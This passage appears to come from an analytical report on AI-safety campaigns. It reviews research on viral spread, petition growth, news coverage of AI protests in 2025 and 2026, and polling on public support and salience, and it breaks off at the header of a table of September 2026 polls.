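*The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) examined chains of person-to-person spread in seven places, including news stories and videos on Twitter, a Facebook app about politics and a paid telephone service. The one most like a campaign was a Yahoo site that asked people to describe a kind act they had done and invite others to take part. Every visitor got a personal link, so the researchers could trace who had recruited whom across email, Facebook and other channels. About 59,000 people took part, and 99% of them either came on their own or were recruited directly by someone who had.

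The other six were similar. Between 73% and 95% of cascades never spread beyond the person who started them, and only 1% to 6% of participants were more than one step from a starter. The researchers found no giant cascades, though they had thought a few might account for most of the spread. Even the four largest, all on Twitter, spread only a few steps, and two of them came from the same new Justin Bieber video.

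That sample was too small to rule out rare exceptions, and Goel and colleagues designed their 2016 study to find them. They traced about a billion cascades of links to news, videos, pictures and petitions posted on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. The average cascade had 1.3 people, for an R of about 0.23, almost the same as in the marketing campaign. Only one in 4,000 reached 100 people.

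Some of those 219,855 larger cascades had long chains, with structural virality scores above 30, while others of similar size were almost pure broadcasts. Bigger cascades were hardly more viral than smaller ones. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for pictures and videos. Pictures and videos with over 10,000 shares had a median score below 3. The size of the largest single broadcast was a better guide to how popular something became than structural virality was.

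Results are similar for other platforms and topics. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) finds almost no relationship between popularity and structural virality for posts on Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. *Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023) reports a median structural virality of 1.33 for tweets about Ireland's abortion referendum. A cascade of three people has that score, so most cascades were tiny even in a passionate national campaign.

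Petitions were the exception among the billion cascades, with a median score between 7 and 8 at every cascade size, though the category also included Kickstarter fundraising pages. Goel and colleagues suspect that few large accounts broadcast petitions, since celebrities prefer to post personal pictures. If they're right, a petition's high score partly reflects a lack of large accounts sharing it.

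A message with a low R can still occasionally spread widely. In simulations, Goel and colleagues best matched the large cascades with an R of only about 0.5, on a network where a few users have enormous followings. Most cascades died quickly, but now and then one reached one of these users, who broadcast it. Internet chain letters come closest to a real epidemic in this literature, and an earlier estimate put their R at about 0.99. One such letter passed through hundreds of generations, but this took more than ten years, which is too slow for a campaign with a vote next month.

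Goel and colleagues concluded from the 2012 data that plans to set off a "social epidemic" were unrealistic. They advised marketers to recruit many people to start sharing a message and to aim for slightly more spread from each.

### Why success is hard to predict or repeat

Testing how much of a hit's success comes from its quality would require running history several times with the same material. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did roughly that in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

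The researchers randomly assigned visitors to one of two conditions. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the rest into eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who saw no counts.

In all eight worlds, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than among the independent visitors. Which songs became popular also varied from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers listed songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. Some of that effect may have come from position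 on the page, since people tend to start at the top of a list, but social media feeds also put popular posts first.

In a follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters swapped the download counts so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the overall ranking did not stay reversed.

The experiment tested songs, not political messages, and excluded advertising, critics and friends' recommendations. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, which would make real hits even harder to predict. A campaign that studies its one successful video sees only one of the ways its release could have gone. It can copy the video's length, opening and music, but not the luck that helped it spread early on. The same caution applies to explanations of why the Anthropic resignation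 post of September 2026 drew more views than other researchers' posts.

In March 2012, the British government's petition site began listing on its front page the six petitions with the most signatures in the past hour. *How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018) treats this change as a natural experiment and compares signing before and after it. The total number of signatures per day did not rise, but the most popular petitions gained signatures while the others lost them. The researchers infer that a fair number of visitors arrived without a cause in mind and signed what they saw first. A campaign that gets onto such a list can therefore grow quickly without any increase in the public's willingness to act.

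### Why wide spread does not show that a claim is true

An information cascade happens when people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described the mechanism in 1992. Suppose people check a claim one after another and announce their verdicts. Each person's own finding is right two times in three, and each can see the earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. Anyone who sees the evidence as evenly split goes with their own finding.

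If the first two people say the claim is true, the third should agree even if her own check pointed the other way, because she has two findings against one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so no verdict after the second adds information, and a million people agreeing can provide no more evidence than the first two. With these numbers, the crowd settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If a thousand people had instead written down their findings in private, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

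*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how public fears can grow through repetition. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When a danger gets more discussion, examples come to mind more easily, so more people find it plausible and talk about it. Some people also repeat the worry, or keep their doubts quiet, because they don't want to seem callous. Kuran and Sunstein's examples include the alarm over buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State in the late 1970s. They argued that such episodes can push governments into spending heavily on small risks, and they called activists who start them on purpose "availability entrepreneurs".

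AI safety campaigners fit that description, but so does anyone who publicises a real and neglected danger. Kuran and Sunstein accepted that availability cascades can do good by drawing attention to such dangers. The process also works in reverse, because people who hear only reassurance find a danger harder to imagine. A warning's millions of views are not evidence about AI, so it is a mistake for campaigners to cite them as vindication or for critics to cite them as proof of a panic. A post's share count also includes people who shared it to mock or rebut it.

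### How petitions grow and stall

Government petition sites provide unusually complete data because they record failed petitions as well as successful ones. Hale, Margetts and Yasseri (2013), in *Petition Growth and Success Rates on the UK No. 10 Downing Street Website*, followed 8,326 petitions from 2009 to 2011, when a petition needed 500 signatures to get an official reply. Only 534 (6%) reached that number. Of these, 230 reached it on their first day, half within two days, and all but 31 within a month.

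The government then opened a new site with much higher thresholds. A petition needed 10,000 signatures for an official response and 100,000 to qualify for a debate in Parliament. UK Parliament's current site uses the same thresholds. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts (2013), in *Modeling the rise in Internet-based petitions*, recorded every petition's signature count each hour for 18 months. The 7.3 million signatures were spread very unevenly across 19,789 petitions.

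| Signatures | Share of petitions that got there |
| --- | --- |
| More than one | About 50% |
| 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 (official response) | 0.7% |
| 100,000 (considered for debate) | 0.1% |

About 140 petitions earned a response and about 20 qualified for a debate. *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (Yasseri, Hale and Margetts, 2017) added about 1,800 petitions from the White House site We the People, 0.7% of which reached 100,000 signatures. That share is seven times as high as in the first set of petitions, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the White House site listed a petition publicly only after its first 100 signatures, which kept the weakest attempts out of the data. Success rates also depend on how many signatures governments require. According to Pew Research Center, the share of White House petitions that earned a response fell over the years,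 largely because the administration raised its threshold.

Theories of collective action usually predict an S-shaped curve, in which support builds slowly, reaches a tipping point, takes off and finally levels out. Yasseri, Hale and Margetts found nothing like the slow start, even in hourly data. Successful petitions grew fastest at the beginning and slowed from there. They fitted the growth with a simple equation:

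*N(t + 1) = N(t) × (1 + μ × r(t))*

*N(t)* is the number of signatures after *t* hours, μ is that petition's appeal, and *r(t)* is an "outreach factor" that shrinks with time for every petition on the site. *r(t)* fell to 0.1% after ten hours in Britain and thirty hours in America. A British petition with 3,000 signatures after ten hours would gain only about 24 in the next hour, down from an average of 300 an hour. An R below 1 would produce a similar decline. If 1,000 people share a petition at launch and R is 0.5, they bring in 500 more, who bring in 250, then 125.

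Petitions that reached 100,000 signatures within three months had about 3,000 after ten hours, on average. Yasseri and colleagues conclude that a petition's fate is "virtually set" after 24 hours. The first ten hours supplied only about 3% of the 100,000 signatures, so early growth is mostly useful as a predictor of success. Early signatures may attract others, as in Music Lab, or organisers with large mailing lists and a popular cause may simply get more signatures both early and late. The growth curves can't separate these explanations, so a campaign that bought 3,000 quick signatures couldn't assume the other 97,000 would follow.

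One exception is the petition "Call a General Election", which opened on UK Parliament's site on 20 November 2024 and took more than three days to reach 10,000 signatures. That is about 1,250 every ten hours, less than half the pace of the typical big success. It finished with 3,084,713. The averages describe petitions that are promoted once, at launch, but a large social media account or a newspaper can promote a petition again later.

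Growth also tends to slow once a petition passes a threshold. Hale and colleagues saw this at 500 signatures on the old site, and *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) reports changes at 10,000 and 100,000 for the 10,950 petitions accepted between 2015 and 2017. Organisers may stop promoting a petition that has reached its target, or visitors may think it no longer needs their signatures. A count that stalls just above 100,000 is therefore weak evidence that the public has lost interest.

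Two AI petitions from October 2026 show how much early support can differ. Pownall's petition, *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres*, asked the government to examine the centres' effects on wildlife, water and energy, and to consider a pause on new ones. It opened on 26 October, passed 10,000 signatures by 29 October and later stood at 28,882. Bailey's petition, *Seek legally binding international rules on military AI and autonomous weapons*, opened ten days before Pownall's and asked Britain to support a treaty. Its count stood at 212. Data centres may worry more people than autonomous weapons do, or Pownall may have had more supporters to email on the first morning, but the public counts don't show which explanation is right.

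### Shorter bursts of attention

Attention to online petitions fades quickly, and attention to news links fades even faster. On the old Downing Street site, half of all petitions had collected their last signature within 27 days, though most stayed open for a year. An earlier study of Digg, a site where users voted for stories, found that a story's novelty lost half its effect in about an hour.

Bursts of attention also appear to be getting shorter. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) measured how long popular hashtags stayed in Twitter's top fifty. The average fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. The paper found similar acceleration in film ticket sales, Google searches and, over a much longer period, phrases in books. Peaks in attention came more often, with faster rises and falls, but were no higher.

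The study measured how long a topic holds public attention, so newspapers were misleading when they reported the result as a shrinking attention span. Individuals might concentrate as well as ever. The proposed explanation is that more items compete for roughly the same amount of attention, so people lose interest in each one sooner. Wikipedia and scientific papers didn't show the same acceleration, which suggests that it comes more from competition for novelty than from a general change in readers. The hashtag data end in 2016, before TikTok opened outside China, so the current figure for short video is unknown. A campaign that relies on trending topics should still plan for a peak that lasts hours and have its petition or meeting invitation ready before the peak starts.

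### Reading a sharing curve in its first days

A campaigner can estimate R early by giving each supporter a personal link, as the Yahoo kindness site did. Suppose 4,000 people sign a petition after an email from the campaign, and another 1,000 arrive through links that signers shared. R is then 1,000 ÷ 5,000, or 0.2. The estimate will be somewhat low at first, because the latest signers haven't had time to share. If it settles at 0.2, the petition won't keep spreading without the campaign's own recruiting, and each signer the campaign recruits will add an average of 1.25 signatures, including their own.

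A campaign can then compare ways to grow. If a better sharing page raised R from 0.2 to 0.3, the same 4,000 starters would yield about 5,700 signatures instead of 5,000. Finding about 570 more starters would have the same effect with R still at 0.2. Raising R helps more when it is already high, since going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total, but hardly any campaign starts from 0.8.

A petition's hourly signature count normally falls well below its first-hour level by the end of the day, so the slowdown isn't a sign that the message failed. A second rise on day three probably has an outside source, such as a news story or a large account. It is worth identifying the source, because the campaign may be able to ask that outlet or account to help again. A petition with neither a fast start nor a later boost from outside will most likely stay small, and the organisers' time is better spent on the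 next attempt.

The curve of total shares doesn't show how a message spread. When Goel and colleagues plotted growth over time, the most and least viral cascades in their sample had almost the same curve, so a steep curve doesn't prove grassroots enthusiasm. The curve also can't show whether people believed the message, whether they agreed with it before they saw it, or what they will do a month later. The film *Kony 2012*, about a Ugandan warlord, passed 100 million views in about six days, but its makers couldn't have predicted from that growth how many viewers would turn up for the day of action they had planned for April.

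## Media pickup: what journalists cover and what coverage does

Media pickup is unpaid coverage of a campaign by news outlets. A news story can reach people who don't follow any campaigners online, and it can restart sharing after the first burst has died down. But the campaign loses control of its message, because reporters choose which parts to print and whom to ask for a reply.

### How to count coverage

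| Measure | What analysts count | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of articles | Stories that mention the campaign | Copies and rewrites look like new stories |
| Outlet audience | Each outlet's readers or visitors, added up | Most visitors never open the story |
| Prominence | Position, length, a place in the headline | Positions on a website change by the hour |
| Tone | Friendly, neutral and hostile stories | A friendly story can leave out the demand |
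| Share of coverage | The campaign's quotes as a share of its own and its opponents' | The total amount of coverage |
| Demand reported | Stories that state what the campaign wants | Whether readers noticed or agreed |

Article counts are easy to inflate by accident. The Guardian's October 2026 report on Pull the Plug also appeared on the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva, and Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* retold it in Croatian. A database would count three articles, but only the Guardian did the reporting.

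Audience figures can be much less accurate. If a site with 20 million monthly visitors runs a story that 10,000 people open, a campaign that claims a "potential reach" of 20 million overstates the story's readership by a factor of 2,000. Coverage in small outlets can still be worth having. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* reports that people avoid news sources they don't know, but that those who do read them change their opinions about as much as readers of established outlets do.

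A campaign's share of media coverage can fall while its coverage grows. Suppose that in one month's stories about an AI bill, campaigners are quoted 20 times and companies 50 times, so campaigners have 29% of the two groups' quotes. If campaigners are quoted 40 times the next month and companies 150 times, the campaigners' coverage has doubled but their share has fallen to 21%.

Public relations firms have often estimated the dollar value of coverage using advertising value equivalence, which prices a story as if it were an advertisement of the same size. If a newspaper charges $40,000 for a full-page advertisement, a half-page article is valued at $20,000. Some firms then multiply that figure by a number such as three, reasoning that readers trust news more than advertising, and report $60,000.

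The measurement industry's own guidelines, the Barcelona Principles of 2010, reject this method. The price of advertising space doesn't show how a story affected its readers, and a hostile half page is valued at the same $60,000 as a friendly one. The list price is also usually higher than what advertisers pay, and no good evidence supports the multiplier. The principles call for measuring outcomes instead, such as what the audience learned, thought or did.

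### Which protests get into the news

To find out how journalists choose which protests to cover, researchers need a list of protests that doesn't come from the news. In *Images of Protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996) compared police permit records for demonstrations in Washington, D.C., with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the evening news of three television networks. About 13% of some 1,200 demonstrations got any coverage in 1982, compared with about 7% of some 1,850 in 1991. The number covered fell slightly even though the number of demonstrations rose by about half.

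The two best predictors of coverage were a protest's size and whether its subject was already in the news. Reporters were more likely to notice a small protest about a war that was on the front pages than a similar protest about something else.

Oliver and Myers (1999), in *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, checked police records of 382 public events in a small American city and found that its two newspapers had reported 32% of them. The papers favoured large events, events in central locations and events involving conflict. Local papers probably cover a higher share of events because they have fewer to choose from.

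Novelty attracts coverage less reliably than campaigners tend to assume. Andrews and Caren (2010), in *Making the News*, surveyed 187 local environmental groups in North Carolina and collected two years of newspaper stories about them. Professional groups with routine tactics got more coverage than confrontational or volunteer-led ones, and groups working on new issues got less than those working on issues the papers already followed. A strange event may get one story, but established organizations with a press contact get quoted regularly.

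AI campaigns have had plenty of one-story coverage. In November 2025 an investigator walked on stage during a talk by Sam Altman and the basketball coach Steve Kerr and served Altman with a subpoena to testify at a trial of Stop AI members. The stunt combined a famous man, a confrontation and novelty, and it made national headlines (Morgan, 2026, in UnHerd). The petrol bomb at Altman's home also brought the protest groups attention, but it was unfavourable. Fortune profiled them because of the attack and quoted a warning that apocalyptic talk about AI could radicalise anxious young followers.

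*Go Mobilize*, which compares AI protests with those against genetically modified food, argues that small AI protests have received a lot of coverage for their size. That may be true, but nobody has records of AI protests comparable to the Washington police records. Campaigners remember the protests that made the news, and a list of those can't show how many others got no coverage.

### Stories that leave out the demand

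Sociologists use "selection bias" for bias in which events reporters cover, and "description bias" for bias in how they portray those events. In *From Protest to Agenda Building*, Smith, McCarthy and colleagues (2001) examined news coverage of demonstrations in Washington. Many stories described details such as the crowd, the arrests and the street theatre, but gave little space to the issue behind the protest. The researchers concluded that even when protesters succeeded in getting coverage, it could undermine their aims.

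A protest's cause and tactics both affect how journalists cover it. Kilgo and Harlow (2019), in *Protests, Media Coverage, and a Hierarchy of Social Struggle*, found that Texas newspapers covered protests against racism in more delegitimising ways than protests about health, immigrants' rights or the environment. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) found that nonviolent American protests in the 1960s, especially those attacked by police or mobs, turned coverage towards civil rights, while violence by protesters turned it towards riots and crime.

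This leaves small groups with a dilemma. The tactics that get three people into a newspaper are unusual enough to become the story.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, who had co-founded Stop AI and left it the month before, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, the video maker who disputed the estimates of his viewer minutes, began one outside Google DeepMind in London, and Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped within about a week, after he fainted and two doctors advised him to end the fast. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days on water, vitamins and electrolytes.

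A hunger strike by three people got coverage that most marches don't get. Morgan lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets. Trazzi's *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* adds The Telegraph and Sky News. Dazed published Waite's interview, *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'* (2025).

The stories often simplified the strikers' demand. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to halt development if the other companies did the same. SF Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) included that condition in the text, but its headline said the men were "calling for an end to AI". The summary above Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) left out the condition and said they wanted AI companies to halt development. Even the summary of Trazzi's own first-person account, *I'm on a hunger strike outside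 DeepMind's office in London* (2025), said he was urging DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to halt new releases.

DeepMind could accept the conditional demand without giving up anything until its rivals agreed, but if it halted alone, it would lose the market to them. Readers who saw only the headlines would reasonably have thought the strikers were asking for something no company would agree to.

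Reichstadter's demands were broader. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives and to use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and he wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. He also left a letter for Amodei with a security guard, asking for a meeting. According to Morgan, neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded.

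Some people in AI safety thought the strikes were a mistake that would make their concerns look more marginal. Four months later, Trazzi still defended his strike and said that DeepMind employees had supported it internally. By then Hassabis had come close to the position Trazzi had asked for. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he replied "I think so", according to a newsletter by Robert Wright excerpted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Nothing in the exchange connects his answer to the strike outside his office. The question was hypothetical, and Hassabis added that he was already on record about what he'd like to see happen, including scientific collaboration as the technology neared human level.

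### The London march of February 2026

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer reported an estimate of 300 people at the march's peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) claimed "thousands". In *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Evans (2026) estimated that 100 people attended the opening rally. The highest figure is at least twenty times the lowest. Since size is one of the best predictors of coverage, organisers have a reason to give high estimates.

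Three hundred people is a tiny turnout for a London protest, but MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal still ran stories about it. It probably helped that this was the largest protest of its kind so far, which a small movement can claim almost every time it grows. AI was also prominent in the news that week because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, although the marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about the dispute had not been following it.

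The tone varied a good deal. Transformer treated the march as a possible start of a broad coalition. Evans, in The Spectator, mocked it and dwelt on the speaker's leather skirt and the promise of a free hot meal. Each story would count as one article, and advertising value equivalence would assign it a monetary value based on its length.

Transformer's long and sympathetic report gave PauseAI's general aim and Pull the Plug's call for citizens' assemblies, but left out the march's immediate demand, that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. The reporter was not entirely to blame, because the speeches made the demand easy to miss. Speakers talked about Apple's App Store prices, autonomous weapons and whether big tech companies could be trusted with people's jobs, data and children. One attendee complained in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* that the speeches had attacked monopolies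 and nuclear-powered data centres, and thought the event seemed like a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies.

Transformer recorded no reply from the companies. PauseAI's British branch marched again in November, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put the demand in the headline and restated the February demand in the text. A march with one organiser and one demand seems to have been easier to report accurately. Pull the Plug's march on 5 December had a wider set of backers, and the coverage was vaguer. Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) described a call for "people-led regulation", while ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) stressed a pause in building data centres. Neither description conveys Pull the Plug's demand for binding citizens' assemblies.

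### The speech at Canva's conference

In September 2026, a protester climbed onto a chair at a London event run by the design company Canva. She interrupted a panel called "Why London, Why Now?" and kept talking while security staff removed her.

The clip's spread on Instagram seems to have led the Washington Post to cover it. Editors take less risk in covering a clip that is already popular. However, the Guardian reported the figure of 153,000 likes a month later, so some of the likes may have come after the newspaper coverage.

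The Guardian quoted her as saying that the men in charge of AI were at best "completely incompetent" and at worst leading everyone into disaster, but it didn't mention what she wanted done. Two foreign outlets reported her demands. Kurir's *AI krade od ljudi*, in Serbia, said she had called for a moratorium on new data centres and more public involvement in decisions about AI. It also warned readers that her figure of a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was her own claim, not an established fact. The Turkish report *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı* quoted the speech at length, including her call to suspend some AI activities and give ordinary people a say.

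Two months later, Canva let users turn off AI tools and hide most AI-made images. Collins (2026), in *You can now turn off AI content and features on Canva*, credited user complaints. The protest might have added to the pressure, but the only evidence for that is the timing. The change also has little to do with data centres or public votes.

### An experiment with real news outlets

These cases can't show what coverage does to public debate, because the events that lead to news stories also prompt conversation directly. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, dealt with this by deciding at random when stories would appear. They spent years persuading American outlets to take part. The 33 outlets that joined the main experiment were mostly small and included The Nation, Ms. Magazine and The Chicago Reporter.

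Each run worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or abortion.
2. A group of two to five outlets picked a specific subject within it, and each prepared a story.
3. The researchers found two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news on the topic.
4. A coin flip decided which week the outlets would publish, usually on the Tuesday. In the other week they were to carry on as normal.
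5. The researchers compared Twitter posts in the two weeks.

They repeated this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016. Surprise events could still happen, but the coin flip made them equally likely in either week.

| Outcome | Average effect of publishing |
| --- | --- |
| Articles in the policy area | 10.66 instead of 7.72, or about 3 more |
| Posts in the policy area, first day | 4,442 more (19.4%) |
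| Posts in the policy area, whole week | 13,166 more |
| Posts on the articles' specific subject, whole week | About 570 more |
| Share of opinionated posts that agreed with the articles | About 2.3 percentage points higher |

Three extra articles led to over 13,000 extra posts, or about 4,500 each. The researchers' headline figure of a 62.7% increase compares a week's extra posts with the number of posts on an average day. Compared with the whole week's posts, the increase was 10.4%. The effect had almost disappeared by the sixth day.

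The extra posts came from more people, not just from the same users posting more. On the first day, about 3,300 more people than usual joined the discussion. The increase was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across the country's four main regions.

Very few of the posts were about the specific subject the outlets had covered. If the story was about a protest in support of young immigrants, most of the new posts were about immigration in general. This is perhaps the study's most important finding for campaigns. Coverage of a proposed ban on superintelligence might get thousands of people talking about AI, while only a few hundred mention the ban.

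The result on opinion is also weaker than it looks. If half the posts that took a side would have agreed with the articles without publication, a little over 52% would agree after it. People on both sides posted more, but supporters' posts increased more than opponents', so the share could have shifted without anyone changing their mind. King and colleagues had not designed the experiment to measure this shift precisely, and it was statistically significant only when they pooled five or six days.

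MediaShift (2017) quoted the trade association that had helped organise the outlets as saying that even small ones could have a "dramatic effect" on the national conversation. "Dramatic" is a strong word for a rise of a tenth that lasted less than a week, though the rise is large for three articles. The researchers noted that an episode of the television drama *Scandal* produced about a hundred times as much Twitter activity. Larger outlets may have a much greater effect. When the New York Times reported a study of fracking and drinking water during a quiet spell, posts about water rose by more than 300% in a day. That was a single case without randomisation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

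AI was not among the experiment's 11 topics, and Twitter has changed since 2016. The experiment also excluded breaking news, which is how most AI protests reach the papers. It measured public discussion, and effects on individual readers could be different. Anand, King and colleagues (2025) later worked with a major outlet on four experiments about what citizens know and think, and the word "Limited" in their title, *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, suggests smaller effects on persuasion.

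### From the news to parliament

Political scientists have a standard way of testing whether lawmakers follow the news. They sort news stories and parliamentary business by topic, measure how much attention each topic gets in each period, and look at which moves first. In simplified form:

*attention in parliament now = a × attention in parliament before + b × attention in the news before + other factors*

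If b is positive, lawmakers took up a topic more after it had been in the news than their own earlier interest would predict.

*The Mass Media's Political Agenda-Setting Power* (Walgrave, Soroka and Nuytemans, 2008) applied this approach to Belgium for the years 1993 to 2000. The media had some influence on what politicians dealt with. Newspapers had more influence than television, and parliament followed the news somewhat more than the government did. The effect was larger for crime and the environment than for the economy or foreign policy.

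Van Aelst and Walgrave (2011), in *Minimal or Massive?*, compared politicians' own accounts with statistical studies. Members of parliament rate the media as very powerful, while the statistical studies find moderate effects. Part of the gap may arise because much political news begins with politicians. If a minister's speech leads to a news story, and a member of parliament then asks a question about the story, it can seem to that member that the newspaper set the agenda, even though the story began with the minister.

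Protesters appear to influence parliament mainly through the news. *The Media as a Dual Mediator of the Political Agenda-Setting Effect of Protest* (Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues, 2016) examined six Western European countries. It found that protests that got coverage increased media attention to the underlying issue, which then moved the issue up the parliamentary agenda. The effect on parliament depends on coverage of the issue itself, so a story about a leather skirt or a man on a folding chair may not produce it.

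Lawmakers also choose which news to use. Green-Pedersen and Stubager (2010) found that parties in Denmark took up stories mainly when they stood to gain from the topic. In countries where no party has made AI safety its own issue, lawmakers may have no reason to act on the coverage. But a party looking for a new way to attack its opponents could take up the issue quickly after a bad incident.

All of these studies measure attention, and most measure the forms that take politicians the least effort. One member can ask a parliamentary question with a day's work, whereas a law needs drafting, time in the schedule and a majority, and it provokes opposition. In a review of earlier research, *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (2006), Walgrave and Van Aelst distinguished symbolic responses, such as speeches and questions, from substantial ones, such as legislation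 and budgets. They expected the media to have more influence on symbolic responses, which politicians can produce while a story is still in the news.

Outside events also make a campaign's effect harder to trace, because they can prompt reporters and politicians to act at the same time. Around the time of the two London marches in late 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent regulation of AI. ETV Bharat's report on the December march mentioned the call but attributed it to an AI-enabled cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. An analyst who compared only the dates of marches, articles and speeches could easily mistake Burnham's response to the cyberattack for a response to the marches.

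## Public support and salience: agreeing with a campaign and caring about it

Lawmakers considering taking up a cause usually want to know what voters think of it, so campaigns show them polls. Polls can measure support, which is the share of people who agree with a campaign's demand when asked, and salience, which is how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues. In 2026, polls on limiting AI mostly found high support and low salience.

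### How pollsters measure each

The simplest way to measure support is to read out a statement and ask whether people agree. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and Guardrails Action, which wants strong AI rules, did this with more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Between 60% and 65% in each state agreed that AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). But people give up nothing by agreeing, and some tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out.

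Asking people how important something is often works more like a measure of support than of salience. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC, the Associated Press's polling partnership with the University of Chicago, that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports almost the same figure for protecting workers, and majorities for limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. People can call all four goals very important because they don't have to choose among them.

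Asking voters to rank issues makes them set priorities. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026, in which 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. The result is striking, though the "don't care" in the title is too strong, since AI could be someone's third issue.

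It also follows that only about 2% of voters (27% minus 25%) both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. The other 4% who ranked AI that high did not think extinction likely. These figures are rough, based on perhaps 60 and 120 people, but they suggest that most voters who already prioritise AI do so for some other reason.

The issues a poll lists affect the answers, so pollsters also ask open questions. Since the 1930s, Gallup has asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

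Open questions also work for narrower subjects. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. Many more people call AI a threat when a pollster suggests it than name it unprompted.

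### Why 70% support may not change a vote

Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters support a policy, 250 oppose it and 50 are unsure. If 2% of supporters and 10% of opponents would change their vote over it, a candidate who backs the policy gains 14 votes and loses 25, a net loss of 11 despite taking the more popular position. With these levels of support, the candidate avoids a net loss only if supporters are at least 36% as likely as opponents to change their vote over the policy (250 ÷ 700).

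Background checks for gun buyers are the usual American example of a popular policy that has struggled in Congress. The intense opponents of AI limits may be companies and donors more than ordinary voters, but a candidate who fears their advertising must similarly weigh a policy's popularity against the opposition to it.

Voters also need to see a difference between the candidates on AI for the issue to affect their vote. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Someone who wants a pause but thinks neither candidate would pursue one will choose between them on something else.

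Asking people how they would vote has the same problem. In the three-state poll, about three-quarters of respondents, and about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate funded by the AI industry's political groups. But the question gives only that one fact about the candidate. In an actual election, voters would know the candidate's party and position on abortion, and many would never have heard who paid for the advertisements.

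Public support has some value even when salience is low, because a lawmaker who already wants to back a bill can do so with little fear of losing votes. Salience can also rise quickly. In July 2026, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 28% of likely voters named threats to democracy as their top issue, up ten points in a month, while the economy fell eleven points to 27%. Immigration had 16% and healthcare 13%, leaving 16% for all other issues combined. Because each voter has only one top issue, AI could gain ten points only if that many voters switched to it from other issues.

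### Four polls from September 2026

On 8 September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that spread widely. Four polls later that month seemed to differ considerably on how much Americans wanted to restrain AI.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
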